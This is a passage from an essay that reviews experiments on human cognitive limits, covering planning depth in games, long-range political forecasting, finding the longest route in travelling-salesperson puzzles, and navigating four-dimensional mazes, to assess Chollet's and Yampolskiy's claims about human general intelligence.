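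He might have done better to choose a problem that people cannot break into small steps. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on several others, so that participants had to consider all the variables together to answer correctly. Their accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. This is a more direct test of how much the mind can handle at once. But the participants had far less practice than Faloon's 250 hours, and his results from the first four days would also have looked like proof of a fixed limit.

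### Looking ahead in a game

Chollet's other "obvious" example, planning more than a few years ahead, involves two abilities. A planner has to work out where a long series of actions would lead, and has to know what the world will be like when the later actions are taken. Chess requires only the first, because the rules specify exactly what each move does. Someone designing a pension system for 2060 needs both, and may need the second more.

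Looking many steps ahead is hard because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. With two options at each step, eight steps give 256 sequences. With 35, which is typical of a chess position, four steps give about 1.5 million. People can examine only a few of these, so how well they plan depends on which ones they leave out.

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Quentin Huys and colleagues, 2012) tested how people plan a sequence of moves. Participants learned a small maze of six locations, with two possible moves from each. Each move had a fixed value. It gained 140 or 20 points, lost 20, or lost a larger amount, which was 140, 100 or 70 depending on the group. Participants were then given a starting location and a set number of moves, from two to eight, and had to find the sequence with the highest total.

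Huys and colleagues found that people tended to stop exploring a sequence as soon as it reached the large loss. When the loss was 140 points, this was a sensible shortcut, because later gains rarely made up for it. When the loss was only 70, the best sequence often went through it to reach a gain of 140, but people still tended to stop there. They pruned the tree of possibilities by reflex, without checking whether this helped. A follow-up, *Interplay of Approximate Planning Strategies* (2015), found that people also divided long problems into shorter ones and came to reuse favourite runs of moves as single units, much as Faloon grouped digits.

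Practice makes people look further ahead. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a two-player game. Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is simple enough to model on a computer but has roughly 10¹⁶ possible positions, so nobody can play it from memory.

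Van Opheusden and colleagues used a model to infer how many moves ahead players think, since this cannot be observed directly. The model scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row, explores the most promising moves first, drops poor ones, and sometimes omits a feature. The researchers fitted the model to each person's choices, then measured how deeply it searched. To check that it reflected real thinking, they tested whether it also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked on the board.

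Thirty people played over five sessions. As they improved, their estimated planning depth increased and they overlooked fewer features. The same pattern appeared in data from more than a million people who played the game on their phones. The estimates depend on the model, but it also predicted response times and eye movements, which is a good reason to trust them. People can therefore learn to search deeper in a game. It is less clear how much deeper they could search with more training, and a game on this board lasts at most 36 moves.

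### Forecasting over decades

Planning over years depends on forecasting, where the evidence looks much worse for people. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who had made predictions about politics and economics, starting in the 1980s. Many questions had three possible answers, such as that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. On average, the experts did slightly worse than if they had given each answer an equal chance. Simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue, beat the experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years ahead. This fits Chollet's "beyond a few years" well.

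The questions may partly explain this, though. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues examined longer forecasts, for which experts in 1988 and 1997 had estimated the chances of certain changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were deliberately easier because they covered things that change slowly: which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and which would have their borders redrawn.

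A high score on questions like these means little by itself, because most borders do not move in any given decade and a person who always predicted no change would usually be right. A better measure is whether people who know more about the subject do better than those who know less. Specialists beat experts in other fields on nuclear weapons, but not on borders. So knowledge can improve forecasts somewhat over decades, but only on some subjects, and it may not help even when a subject changes slowly.

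Training improves short-range forecasts. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, analysed four years of a forecasting tournament run by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. Forecasters given less than an hour of training, on topics such as using base rates and averaging several estimates, were between 6% and 11% more accurate than those given none. But the tournament's questions typically resolved within months.

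Nobody has tried the same thing with 25-year forecasts, and it would be difficult. In his first weeks Faloon got up to 55 lists a day and knew at once whether he had been right. Someone who starts making 25-year forecasts at 20 will be 45 before the first results come in. They could make hundreds at once, but even with the generous 120-year lifespan that Yampolskiy uses, they could complete only four rounds of forecasting and feedback. Practising on past events would be quicker, but people usually know how those turned out. An experimenter could disguise the cases or choose obscure ones, and this would be a fairer test of what people can learn than any study so far.

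Even a perfectly trained forecaster might fail, because some things may be unpredictable for anyone. In many physical systems, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand, so measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about 40. In general, if errors double in time d, improving precision by a factor of F extends the forecast by d × log₂F. Extra precision helps even less in the real atmosphere, because the smallest errors grow fastest, and meteorologists generally put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks.

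It is unclear how closely human affairs resemble the weather, but one large study suggests that they are hard to predict for machines as well as for people. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams of researchers thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine. The teams could use any statistical or machine-learning method to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best predictions were not very accurate, and were only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables. Better data or newer methods might do more, but the machine-learning methods in this study did not find patterns missed by human researchers that made these outcomes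 much easier to predict.

Judging how much of a failure is the forecaster's fault requires a comparison with something that does better using the same information. Tetlock's simple rules did better than the experts at ranges of a few years, so at least that part of the experts' error was avoidable, and people could presumably have avoided it by learning to use the rules. The rest might come from limits on human thought, missing information, or a future that no planner could have foreseen, and none of the studies can separate these causes.

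People can predict much further ahead than a few years when events follow regular patterns. In 1705 Edmond Halley published a prediction that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and an astronomer spotted it on Christmas night that year, long after Halley's death. Halley relied on written observations and Newton's theory, not on his mind alone. But his prediction shows that the number of years isn't the only difficulty, since someone who can easily say where a comet will be in half a century may have no idea who will win an election in three years.

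So long-range foresight is an unproven case. People do it badly, and their short-range forecasts improve with training. To support Yampolskiy's second premise, it would have to be something that another agent could learn and people could not. The AI systems most likely to provide an example are too new for any of their 25-year forecasts to have come due. Testing them on past events raises the same difficulty as testing people, because the text they learned from usually includes what happened next.

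## Finding the longest route instead of the shortest

People's performance on routing puzzles is much easier to judge than their long-range forecasts. The solver can see every point from the start, and for layouts of moderate size a computer can find the best possible route, so researchers can measure exactly how far a person falls short of it. They have done this many times with the Traveling Salesperson Problem (TSP), where the goal is to find the shortest closed route, or tour, through a set of points. In Chollet's example, the goal is to find the longest tour instead.

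The puzzle is hard because there are so many tours. From a given starting point, a solver can visit the other n − 1 points in (n − 1)! orders, or (n − 1) × (n − 2) × … × 1. This counts every tour twice, once in each direction, so n points have (n − 1)!/2 different tours. Five points have 12 tours, ten have 181,440 and 15 have about 44 billion. A computer checking a billion tours a second would need about two years for 20 points and about ten million years for 25.

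Good programs can find the shortest tour without checking every one. Concorde, for example, rules out whole groups of tours that cannot include the shortest, and it has solved a puzzle with 85,900 points, according to *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). But no known method is guaranteed to solve every TSP in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of points, such as n² or n³. The TSP is NP-hard, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

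Finding the longest tour is no harder for a computer than finding the shortest. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) converts one goal into the other by replacing every distance d with m + s − d, where m is the largest distance and s is any positive number. A tour of n points has n links, so a tour of length L now has length n(m + s) − L, and the longest tour under the old distances is the shortest under the new ones. (The new distances generally don't fit any arrangement of points on a page, so this doesn't help someone solving the puzzle by eye.) Finding the longest tour is sometimes easier. Fekete, Johnson and colleagues proved in *The Geometric Maximum Travelling Salesman Problem* (2003) that a fast method exists when distances are measured along a grid of city streets, although finding the shortest tour is still NP-hard. So if people are much worse at finding the longest tour, the reason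 probably lies in how they think rather than in the puzzle.

### How well people find short routes

People are surprisingly good at the ordinary version of the problem, which asks for the shortest route. In *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, MacGregor and Ormerod (1996) gave 45 people puzzles with ten points and 20 people puzzles with 20 points. Participants drew their tours on paper and had at most five minutes for each. MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2000) report in *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* that the average tour was 3.8% longer than the shortest possible for ten points and 6.3% longer for 20. A computer that always moved to the nearest unvisited point produced tours that averaged 6.0% and 11.5% longer than the shortest. On every ten-point puzzle, at least one participant found the shortest tour.

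People also solve these puzzles quickly. Dry, Lee and colleagues, in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (2006), asked 40 people to solve one puzzle of each size from ten points to 120, with no time limit. Solving time rose almost linearly with the number of points, at about six seconds plus 1.7 seconds per point. At that rate a 120-point puzzle would take about three and a half minutes, though it has more than 10¹⁹⁶ possible tours. To exclude drawing time, the researchers timed five other people tracing finished tours and subtracted the result, which left a little over a second of thought per point. The tours got worse as the puzzles grew, but the error levelled off at about 11% above 70 points. Participants had first solved three practice puzzles and learned after each one how close they had come.

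In the largest study so far, Yan and colleagues collected over 20 million tours of 150,000 layouts from 1,107 people, an average of nearly 19,000 tours per person. The layouts had between 10 and 24 points, and the tours were on average about 10% longer than the shortest possible tour. People spent much longer thinking before their first move than before later ones, so they seem to form a rough plan and then carry it out.

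### How they might do it

MacGregor and colleagues think people follow the outline of the layout. If each point were a peg and a rubber band were stretched around them all, the shortest tour would always visit the pegs touching the band in the order the band passes them, though it might turn inwards between two of them to pick up others. People nearly always do the same, as they did in 449 of 455 tours in the 1996 experiments. In the researchers' model, a solver goes round the boundary in one direction and adds each interior point to the stretch of route closest to it. The model's tours were on average about as long as people's. In *It looks easy! Heuristics for combinatorial optimization problems* (Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues, 2006), the same group varied how freely people could use this strategy. In the first experiment, those who were free to follow the boundary came significantly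 closer to the shortest tour.

People may just be avoiding routes that cross themselves. Only 11 of the 455 tours contained a crossing, and any tour that visits the boundary points out of order has to cross itself, so it is difficult to tell whether people are avoiding crossings or following the boundary. *Convex hull or crossing avoidance?* argues that avoiding crossings cannot be a complete explanation. It does leave a lot unexplained, because a layout can have many tours without crossings, some much longer than the best.

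Another possibility is that people group the points, plan a route between the groups, and then work out the route within each. Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues (2021), in *The role of clustering*, had 46 students solve the same 32 layouts twice. On average, 77% of the links in a person's second tour were also in their first. The overlap was about 11 percentage points higher when the points were in clumps than when they were evenly spread, as expected if people start by grouping them. But clumps did not make people faster.

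Yan and colleagues compared their human tours with those of several simple rules, including two that start from the boundary and insert the interior points one by one. On an overall measure of similarity, a second person's tour was closer to a human tour than any rule's tour was, and the shortest tour was closer still. This is weaker evidence against the boundary account than it seems, because the boundary rules' tours shared about 57% of their links with a human tour, while a second person's shared only 50%. The rules did worse on measures that also took account of the order in which the tour visited the points. The comparison also left out MacGregor's model, which moves from point to point as people do.

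### Reversing the goal

In *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006) tested whether people find short tours through general spatial intelligence or a special ability for short routes. They reasoned that people using general spatial intelligence should be equally good at finding long tours, whereas a special ability for short routes should not carry over. Two experiments compared people's performance on the two tasks, the second using 15 randomly placed points.

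Participants were significantly better at finding short tours than long ones. On long tours they also did significantly worse than the furthest-neighbour rule, which always moves to the furthest unvisited point and finally returns to the start. "Significantly" here means that chance would rarely produce such a difference, not necessarily that the difference is large, so Chollet's phrase "degrades severely" is stronger than this finding.

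Habits that help people find short tours are bad for finding long ones. For example, only three tours visit all four corners of a square with sides of length 1. The one around the edge has length 4 and never crosses itself. The other two each use both diagonals and two opposite sides, so they cross themselves in the middle and have length 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. Someone who follows the boundary and avoids crossings will draw the tour around the edge, which is the shortest, even when the goal is to find the longest.

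The furthest-neighbour rule finds the longest route in this puzzle. Starting from A, the route goes to C, the opposite corner, which is √2 away. B and D are both at distance 1 from C, so either can come next. If B is next, only D remains, at a distance of √2, and the return to A adds 1. The total is 2 + 2√2, whichever corner the route starts from.

Crossings add length in larger layouts too. Suppose two links of a tour, AC and BD, cross at X. The direct line from A to B is shorter than the route from A to X to B, and the line from C to D is shorter than the route from C to X to D. Together, AB and CD are therefore shorter than the two crossing links, and the same is true of BC and DA. One of these pairs always reconnects the tour into a single loop, so any tour with such a crossing can be made shorter. A person looking for a long tour should therefore favor crossings.

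A tour also can't be longer than twice the sum of all the points' distances from the centre of the layout. Each point has two links, and going from one point to the next by way of the centre is never shorter than going directly. A tour comes close to this limit only if nearly every link passes near the centre, which makes it a star-shaped tangle, very unlike a loop around the boundary.

The same limit shows that percentage errors on the two tasks are not comparable. If the points are scattered at random in a square with sides of length 1, two of them are on average about 0.52 apart, and a point is on average about 0.38 from the centre. A tour of n points in random order is therefore about 0.52n long, and the longest possible tour is at most about 0.77n. So a person who joined the points at random would already produce a tour about two thirds as long as the limit. On the ordinary task, a random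 tour of 50 points is more than four times as long as the shortest. An answer 20% off the best would therefore be fairly poor on the ordinary task but very poor on the longest-route task. Comparing people with a simple rule is more informative, because the rule is applied to the same points with the same goal.

### A rule that fits in one sentence

These results are good evidence that people's skill at the TSP is partly a skill at finding short routes in particular. Chronicle and colleagues also say the results are consistent with an inherent ability, but they are just as consistent with an acquired one. People take short cuts all their lives and almost never have a reason to take the longest route, so even someone born with no special talent for routes would have had far more practice at finding short ones. Children as young as seven already do well at the TSP, which makes an inherent ability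 somewhat more plausible, but they too have had years of practice from walking around.

General intelligence may also play a part, at least on large puzzles. In a study by Burns, Lee and Vickers, 101 people solved TSPs with 30, 60 and 90 points and took standard psychological tests. Their TSP scores correlated with spatial ability and more strongly with verbal reasoning. Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues discuss this study in *Individual Differences in Optimization Problem Solving* (2008), a collaboration between the group that had proposed a special ability and a rival laboratory. They suggest that people solve easy layouts mainly by perception and rely more on analysis as the puzzles get harder.

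The participants appear to have had no training, which matters more for Yampolskiy's argument. Chronicle and colleagues suggested that their results might differ from the rival laboratory's because its participants learned from the feedback they received after each puzzle. That explanation makes sense only if Chronicle and colleagues' own participants had no such feedback. So the experiment measured only how people do on an unfamiliar task.

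People could do better on this task by using the furthest-neighbour rule that outperformed them, which is to always go to the furthest point not yet visited. They could follow it with a pencil under the same conditions as in the experiment. With 15 points, there are only 13 choices to make after the starting point, since the last point is forced, and most could be made by eye. People might sometimes misjudge which of two points is further away, but such mistakes would usually make little difference to the route's length. There seems to be no published experiment in which people learned this rule, but it would be very surprising if they couldn't. A person could learn to do about as well as the rule in a few minutes.

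Practice also helps with the ordinary puzzle. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) had people attempt TSPs repeatedly with feedback, and their tours improved significantly. But after too many attempts, people became worse at telling good links from bad ones, and the researchers suggest they had run out of ideas. A comparable study of long tours would show how much people could improve on the simple rule with practice.

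None of this refutes Chollet's weaker claim that people are badly adapted to the task. Adults who are excellent at finding short tours did not find an equally good method for finding long ones. A more flexible mind might have noticed at once that it should cross the middle as often as possible. This is clearer evidence of specialisation than people's difficulty with mental multiplication, because finding a long tour takes hardly more steps or memory than finding a short one.

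Route-finding might be human-unlearnable under a much stricter standard, such as matching Concorde, a program that can find the exact shortest tour through tens of thousands of points and prove that no shorter one exists. A person without a computer could learn how the program works and carry out any single step, but would probably die long before finishing. That would satisfy the second premise of Yampolskiy's argument, but it would be a limit on speed, and it would apply to finding the shortest tour, which is the version of the problem people are supposed to be good at.

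### Other hard puzzles

Chollet's remark about random search covers very large puzzles and unfamiliar ones, such as some whose distances are not those of ordinary flat space. In most of the experiments on unfamiliar puzzles, people did much better than random search. Marupudi and colleagues cite work by Walwyn and Navarro showing that people's skill extends to TSPs with city-block distances. But these are still maps that people can look at, so they are only a small step from navigation.

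The vertex cover problem is a larger step, because it has nothing to do with distance. The solver sees points with lines joining some of them, and has to choose as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. It is as hard for computers as the TSP, in the sense that a fast method for either would give a fast method for both. *The Role of the Goal in Solving Hard Computational Problems* (Carruthers, Stege and Masson, 2018) describes an earlier study in which people chose between roughly 4% and 10% more points than necessary, depending on the kind of puzzle. Choosing every point would always be a valid answer, but in a 13-point example in the paper, it would use more than twice as many points as the best solution.

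Carruthers and colleagues also studied how people do when the same kind of puzzle has a different goal. In the independent set problem, the solver looks for the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. The points left out of a smallest vertex cover always form such a set, because a line between two of them would have no chosen point at either end. Solving one puzzle therefore also solves the other, much as turning the distances around makes the longest tour the shortest. The researchers also compared asking people for the best solution with asking for one of a stated size. Someone looking for the smallest cover can't easily tell when to stop, because that requires knowing that no smaller one exists, whereas someone looking for a cover of six points can just count them. The researchers concluded that performance depends partly on how easily people can represent the goal,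 and that earlier studies may have underestimated what people can do.

People may have trouble with long tours partly because they can't easily see which tours are long. They have a visual cue for short ones, since they find tours better-looking the closer they are to the shortest, as Marupudi and colleagues note. Long tours are tangled, and it is hard to tell by eye which of two is longer. Giving people a target length, or showing them their running total, would test whether they are bad at making long tours or only at recognising them.

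Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) tested Chollet's remark about non-Euclidean puzzles most directly, in *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*. They gave people 30 TSPs with 50 cities in two colours, and counted the distance between cities of different colours double, so the nearest city on the page was often not the nearest under the puzzle's rules. People's errors ranged from 3% to 32%, varying much more than on ordinary TSPs. Several people finished all the cities of one colour before moving to the other, which takes only two switches, the fewest possible. Others switched more often to save distance, and one averaged 22 switches. A tour that ignored colour would switch about 25 times if the colours were evenly mixed, so this person seems to have largely ignored the doubling.

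Even an error of 32% is far better than random search. On an ordinary map of 50 points, a random tour is more than four times as long as the shortest, and the best of a million random tours would still be about three times as long. The colours make random tours worse, since about half their links would incur the penalty. Chollet's description does not fit this puzzle, though it may fit others of this kind or layouts with thousands of points. In the experiment by Dry and colleagues, increasing the number of points alone did not bring people's performance anywhere near random search, at least up to 120 points.

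People do worse on some hard problems than on others partly because problems differ in how hard it is to get close to the best answer. For points on a flat page, fast methods can get as close to the shortest tour as anyone likes. For an arbitrary table of distances, no fast method can guarantee a tour within even a thousand times the shortest, unless all NP-hard problems of this kind turn out to have fast solutions. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues gave people tasks that varied in this difficulty and found that their performance followed the theory. So people's excellent results on flat maps are partly due to near-shortest tours being unusually easy to find there, and a poor result elsewhere may reflect a difficulty that every solver faces. That difficulty doesn't explain people's poor results at finding the longest tour, because a trivial rule did better than they did.

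## Reasoning about four-dimensional space

The routing puzzles so far all lie on a flat page, but Chollet's last example, dimensional bias, concerns spaces with more dimensions. He thinks people are "effectively unable to handle 4D and higher". In his account, this is because people solve spatial problems by perception, using brain systems that evolved for getting about on flat ground. These include place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot, and grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced spots across the floor. In that passage he cites research on these cells, but none of the several experiments in which people tried to work in four dimensions.

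### What a fourth dimension is

The fourth dimension in these experiments is another direction in space, not time. A hypercube, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, can be built up in steps. Sliding a point one unit traces a line with two ends. Sliding the line at right angles to itself traces a square with four corners, and sliding the square at right angles to its surface traces a cube with eight. Sliding the cube in a direction at right angles to all of its edges traces a hypercube. No such direction exists in three-dimensional space, but the hypercube's corners and edges can still be calculated. Each slide doubles the number of corners, so a hypercube has 16. It also doubles the edges and adds a new one for every corner that moves, so the cube's 12 edges become 2 × 12 + 8 = 32.

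Distances follow the same pattern. Two points that differ by x, y, z and w in the four directions are √(x² + y² + z² + w²) apart. The opposite corners of a square with sides of length 1 are √2 apart, those of a cube √3, and those of a hypercube √4, or 2.

Walls are harder to picture in four dimensions. A square drawn around a bug traps it only while the bug stays on the page. If the bug can move upwards, it can pass over the lines unless they are replaced by walls with height. Similarly, a person who could move in a fourth direction could leave a locked room without touching the walls, floor or ceiling. To stop them, each wall would have to extend in the fourth direction too, making it a solid block instead of a surface. Four dimensions also allow more kinds of turn. A turn moves one direction towards another, so there is one kind for each pair of directions. This gives one kind in two dimensions,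 three in three dimensions and six in four.

### Pointing back through a maze

A computer can draw a four-dimensional scene on a flat screen by the same method it uses for a three-dimensional one. Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, used this method to test whether people could learn to find their way in four-dimensional space. Five adults played a maze game on their own computers, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. They could choose mazes in two, three or four dimensions.

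Every maze had four straight corridors joined by three right-angle bends. In the four-dimensional mazes, one bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", the researchers' names for the two directions along the fourth dimension. The program tinted things on the hot side red and things on the cold side blue. Players could move only forwards or backwards, so at each bend they had to turn until the next corridor lay straight ahead. At the end, they had to point directly at the start, which was out of sight. The program then gave them their error, the angle between the direction they chose and the correct one. Random pointing gives an average error of 90°.

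Subject 1's error averaged 97.2° over the first ten four-dimensional mazes, no better than chance. It dropped quickly during the first 20 or so mazes, then stayed near 46° until about the 140th. It then fell again, averaging 15.7° over the last ten of 194 mazes.

An error of 46° is much better than chance, but it is not evidence of four-dimensional skill. A player could ignore the first corridor and point to where the second one began, which requires only three-dimensional reasoning. If the corridors have lengths a, b, c and d, this player's error is θ, where tan θ = a/√(b² + c² + d²). If the corridors are equally long, θ is 30°. In the actual mazes, where the lengths varied, a simulated player who did this perfectly had an average error of 28°. One who pointed as inaccurately as Subject 1 did in three dimensions averaged 38°. Aflalo and Graziano therefore required people to do significantly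 better than 28° to be credited with four-dimensional skill.

Four of the five did so. The table gives average errors, in degrees, over the last ten mazes of each kind, with the first ten four-dimensional mazes for comparison.

| Subject | 2D, last ten | 3D, last ten | 4D, first ten | 4D, last ten | 4D mazes played | Minutes in 4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 17.0 | 97.2 | 15.7 | 194 | 323 |
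| 2 | 3.7 | 13.3 | 78.6 | 15.6 | 82 | 189 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 11.6 | 64.3 | 7.6 | 52 | 98 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 62.1 | 16.8 | 62 | 242 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 14.8 | 72.5 | 28.1 | 164 | 215 |

Like Subject 1, Subjects 2, 3 and 4 improved quickly, reached a plateau and then improved again, but they did so sooner. Subject 3 reached the final level by about the 30th maze. Subject 5 took around 75 mazes to reach the first plateau and stopped while still on it, with an error almost exactly at the benchmark. Aflalo and Graziano could not tell whether this person needed more practice or was incapable of learning the task.

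The successful players needed little practice. None spent more than five and a half hours in the four-dimensional mazes, and Subject 3 spent less than two. Subjects 1 and 3 finished with smaller errors in four dimensions than in three.

Earlier experiments at the University of California, Irvine, had more mixed results. According to the Cognitive NeuroSystems Lab's *4D*, people exploring a four-dimensional environment of 18 rooms soon learned to return to the starting room quickly, which they could do by remembering landmarks and routes. When they instead had to judge the starting room's direction and distance, everyone improved, but only two people learned to allow for every kind of four-dimensional turn.

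### Solving the maze by rule

Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020) review this research in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* and report the psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang's objection that people could solve the maze task by algebra, without forming any mental representation of four-dimensional space.

Aflalo and Graziano had tried to exclude simple tricks. In an office building, people can keep track of their floor separately from the layout of each floor. The researchers argued that nobody could track the fourth dimension separately in their mazes, because after a turn, a corridor that was ahead of the player may be to the left, below, or on the cold side.

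However, the player can handle the mixing with a short rule. When a player turns right, whatever was behind them is now on their right. Turning up puts it above them, and turning hot puts it on the hot side. Because each four-dimensional maze has only one bend of each kind, later bends do not change the directions set by earlier ones. Suppose the corridors are 5, 3, 6 and 4 units long and the bends go right, up and hot, in that order. At the end, the start is 5 units to the right, 3 up, 6 hot and 4 behind. To point at it, the player turns about 129° to the right, then 25° up, then 40° towards hot.

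A player could do nearly as well without remembering the lengths. A player who treated all the corridors as equally long would make turns of the same size every time: 135° left or right, 35° up or down, and 30° hot or cold, each to the same side as the corresponding bend. Over mazes like these, the average error would be about 12° to 15°, depending on how the corridors are measured. Subjects 1, 2 and 4 finished no more accurately than that. Only Subject 3, with an error of 7.6°, clearly did better and must have taken the lengths into account.

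Nobody knows whether any of the players found this rule. Finding it would explain their sudden second improvement, but so would an insight into the geometry, which is Aflalo and Graziano's interpretation. So the experiment is good evidence that people can learn to solve these mazes, but weaker evidence that they develop a sense of four-dimensional space.

The distinction matters less for the argument that humans are not general intelligences. Yampolskiy asks whether any human could learn a task, and someone who solves it by a rule has learned it. The rule also has to take the fourth dimension into account, or it could not beat the 28° benchmark. The distinction matters more for Chollet's explanation, because the perceptual system may well be as specialised as he thinks, with people using reasoning to get round its limits.

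### Judging four-dimensional shapes

Withholding feedback can make tricks harder to find. Ogmen and colleagues note that people who learn their score after each attempt can pick up on superficial cues, sometimes without realising it. In a 2009 experiment that they describe, Wang and three co-workers gave no feedback. They showed four adults a series of three-dimensional slices of a five-cornered shape, the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. (Similarly, a ball passing through a sheet of paper would appear on the paper as a circle that grew and then shrank.) The participants judged the shape's angles or the distances between its corners. The true values accounted for 29% to 81% of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the task. The researchers thought the participants were using a primitive, short-lived kind of visual imagery instead of algebra.

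Wang later criticised this test also, because a distance has only one dimension and an angle lies in a plane, even in a four-dimensional object. In 2014 Wang asked three adults to estimate hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. A hypercube with sides 2 units long has a hypervolume of 2⁴, or 16. Participants watched the objects rotate, again without feedback, and their estimates correlated with the true values, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.73. Andrew Frank questioned whether the task required a four-dimensional representation, and Wang defended it in a reply. A shape with a large hypervolume will often look large in an ordinary picture too, so a correlation of this size does not show whether the task required such a representation.

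Miwa, Sakai and Hashimoto (2018) tested more people, who could spend up to three hours exploring a hypercube on a display that let them change their point of view. They then moved between checkpoints in four-dimensional space. Of 12 people, eight reached at least 70% of the checkpoints correctly, three did poorly and one dropped out. In a second experiment, participants saw several views of a hypercube whose sides were different colours and answered questions such as which colour was opposite green. Seven of 12 got at least 70% right, three did poorly and two dropped out. In each experiment a substantial minority failed, as Subject 5 did in the mazes.

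*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can make sense of four-dimensional objects in motion. People wearing a virtual reality headset saw two wire cubes, or two wire hypercubes, one above the other. Both objects rotated, but one also changed shape, and people had up to three seconds to choose the rigid one. The headset could show only the three-dimensional "shadow" of a hypercube, and the shadow of a rotating object can change shape even when the object is rigid, as a wire cube's does. This made the task harder, because viewers had to judge whether a rigid four-dimensional object could produce the changes they saw.

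Six students took part, including one of the researchers. The researchers excluded one participant who scored only 54.9%, when guessing would give 50%. The others scored 99% on cubes and 98% on hypercubes when the changes of shape ran from left to right. They did much worse when the changes ran in and out (67% on cubes and 52.5% on hypercubes, which is close to guessing) or up and down (62% and 72%). Five of the students then repeated the two harder conditions while free to move their heads. Their scores rose to 97% on cubes in both conditions, and to 89% and 92% on hypercubes.

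He and colleagues conclude that people did about as well with hypercubes as with cubes, because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But the study had only five participants, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Participants also did not become more accurate with practice, and the researchers suggest that they may have been using visual abilities they already had. That would count against Chollet if those abilities extend to four dimensions, but not if people were just noticing a wobble in the three-dimensional image.

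*The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, shows how much the result can depend on training. In a pilot experiment, people saw two pictures of a four-dimensional object made of hypercubes and judged whether they showed the same object or its mirror image. When the objects varied and there was no feedback, people did little better than chance. With feedback they did reliably better than chance, and when the same object appeared throughout they were nearly always right, even without feedback. They may have learned how that object looked from various angles without learning much about four-dimensional objects in general. Still, an experimenter who ran only the first condition could have concluded that the task was impossible.

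### Perceiving, reasoning and navigating

Ogmen and colleagues distinguish between perceiving objects, reasoning about them and navigating among them, three abilities that the phrase "handle 4D" conflates. People can have one without another. Ogmen and colleagues mention experiments in which people wore glasses that turned the world upside down. With practice, the wearers could ride a bicycle through city streets, but the world generally still looked upside down to them.

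Chollet's claim holds up best for perception. Some mathematicians have reported being able to picture four-dimensional objects, but no experiment has confirmed that anyone sees them as directly as people see a cube. According to *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure*, someone looking at a drawing of a hypercube sees it switch between as many as 28 three-dimensional interpretations. Each is a view of part of the hypercube, so the viewer sees a succession of three-dimensional objects even though the drawing shows the whole hypercube. Participants in a study by He and colleagues had what the researchers call "3½D perception", meaning that they extracted four-dimensional information from the display without fully experiencing four dimensions.

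The claim that humans cannot handle four-dimensional space is weakest when applied to reasoning. In the 1850s the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli showed that four-dimensional space has exactly six regular shapes, the counterparts of the five regular solids such as the cube. Mathematics students now routinely work with spaces of any number of dimensions. But they do so mostly with symbols on paper, so this is better evidence of what people can do with tools than of what they can do unaided.

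Navigation is an intermediate case. Most people who practised in the four-dimensional mazes learned to point back to the start, but they may have done so by reasoning.

### The bias towards flat ground

Aflalo and Graziano's results also support Chollet, because people did worse with each added dimension. The five participants' average pointing error in the first ten mazes was about 20° in two dimensions, 32° in three and 75° in four. In the last ten, it was 5°, 13° and 17°. Practice had closed most of the gap between three and four dimensions, though people were still clearly best in two. The comparison is rough, because participants chose how much to practise each kind of maze, and there are more ways to point wrongly with more dimensions. But a computer solving the same mazes would only have to track one more number for each added dimension, so most of the difficulty comes from how people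 think.

Kim and Doeller (2024), in *Cognitive Maps for a Non-Euclidean Environment*, found a related and persistent bias. Twenty adults walked on a treadmill while wearing a headset that showed either a flat plain or a planet small enough to walk around in about 18 seconds. They followed two straight corridors, then had to turn and walk straight back to where they had started.

On a sphere, someone who walks from the North Pole to the equator, turns right and walks the same distance along the equator must make another right-angled turn to get home. On flat ground, they would have to turn by 135°. On the planet, participants turned and walked much as if they were on the plain. The flat answer explained 67% of the variation in how far a typical person turned, while the spherical answer explained 50%. Nine of the 20 participants knew that geometry works differently on a sphere, but their bias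 toward the flat answer was just as strong as the others'.

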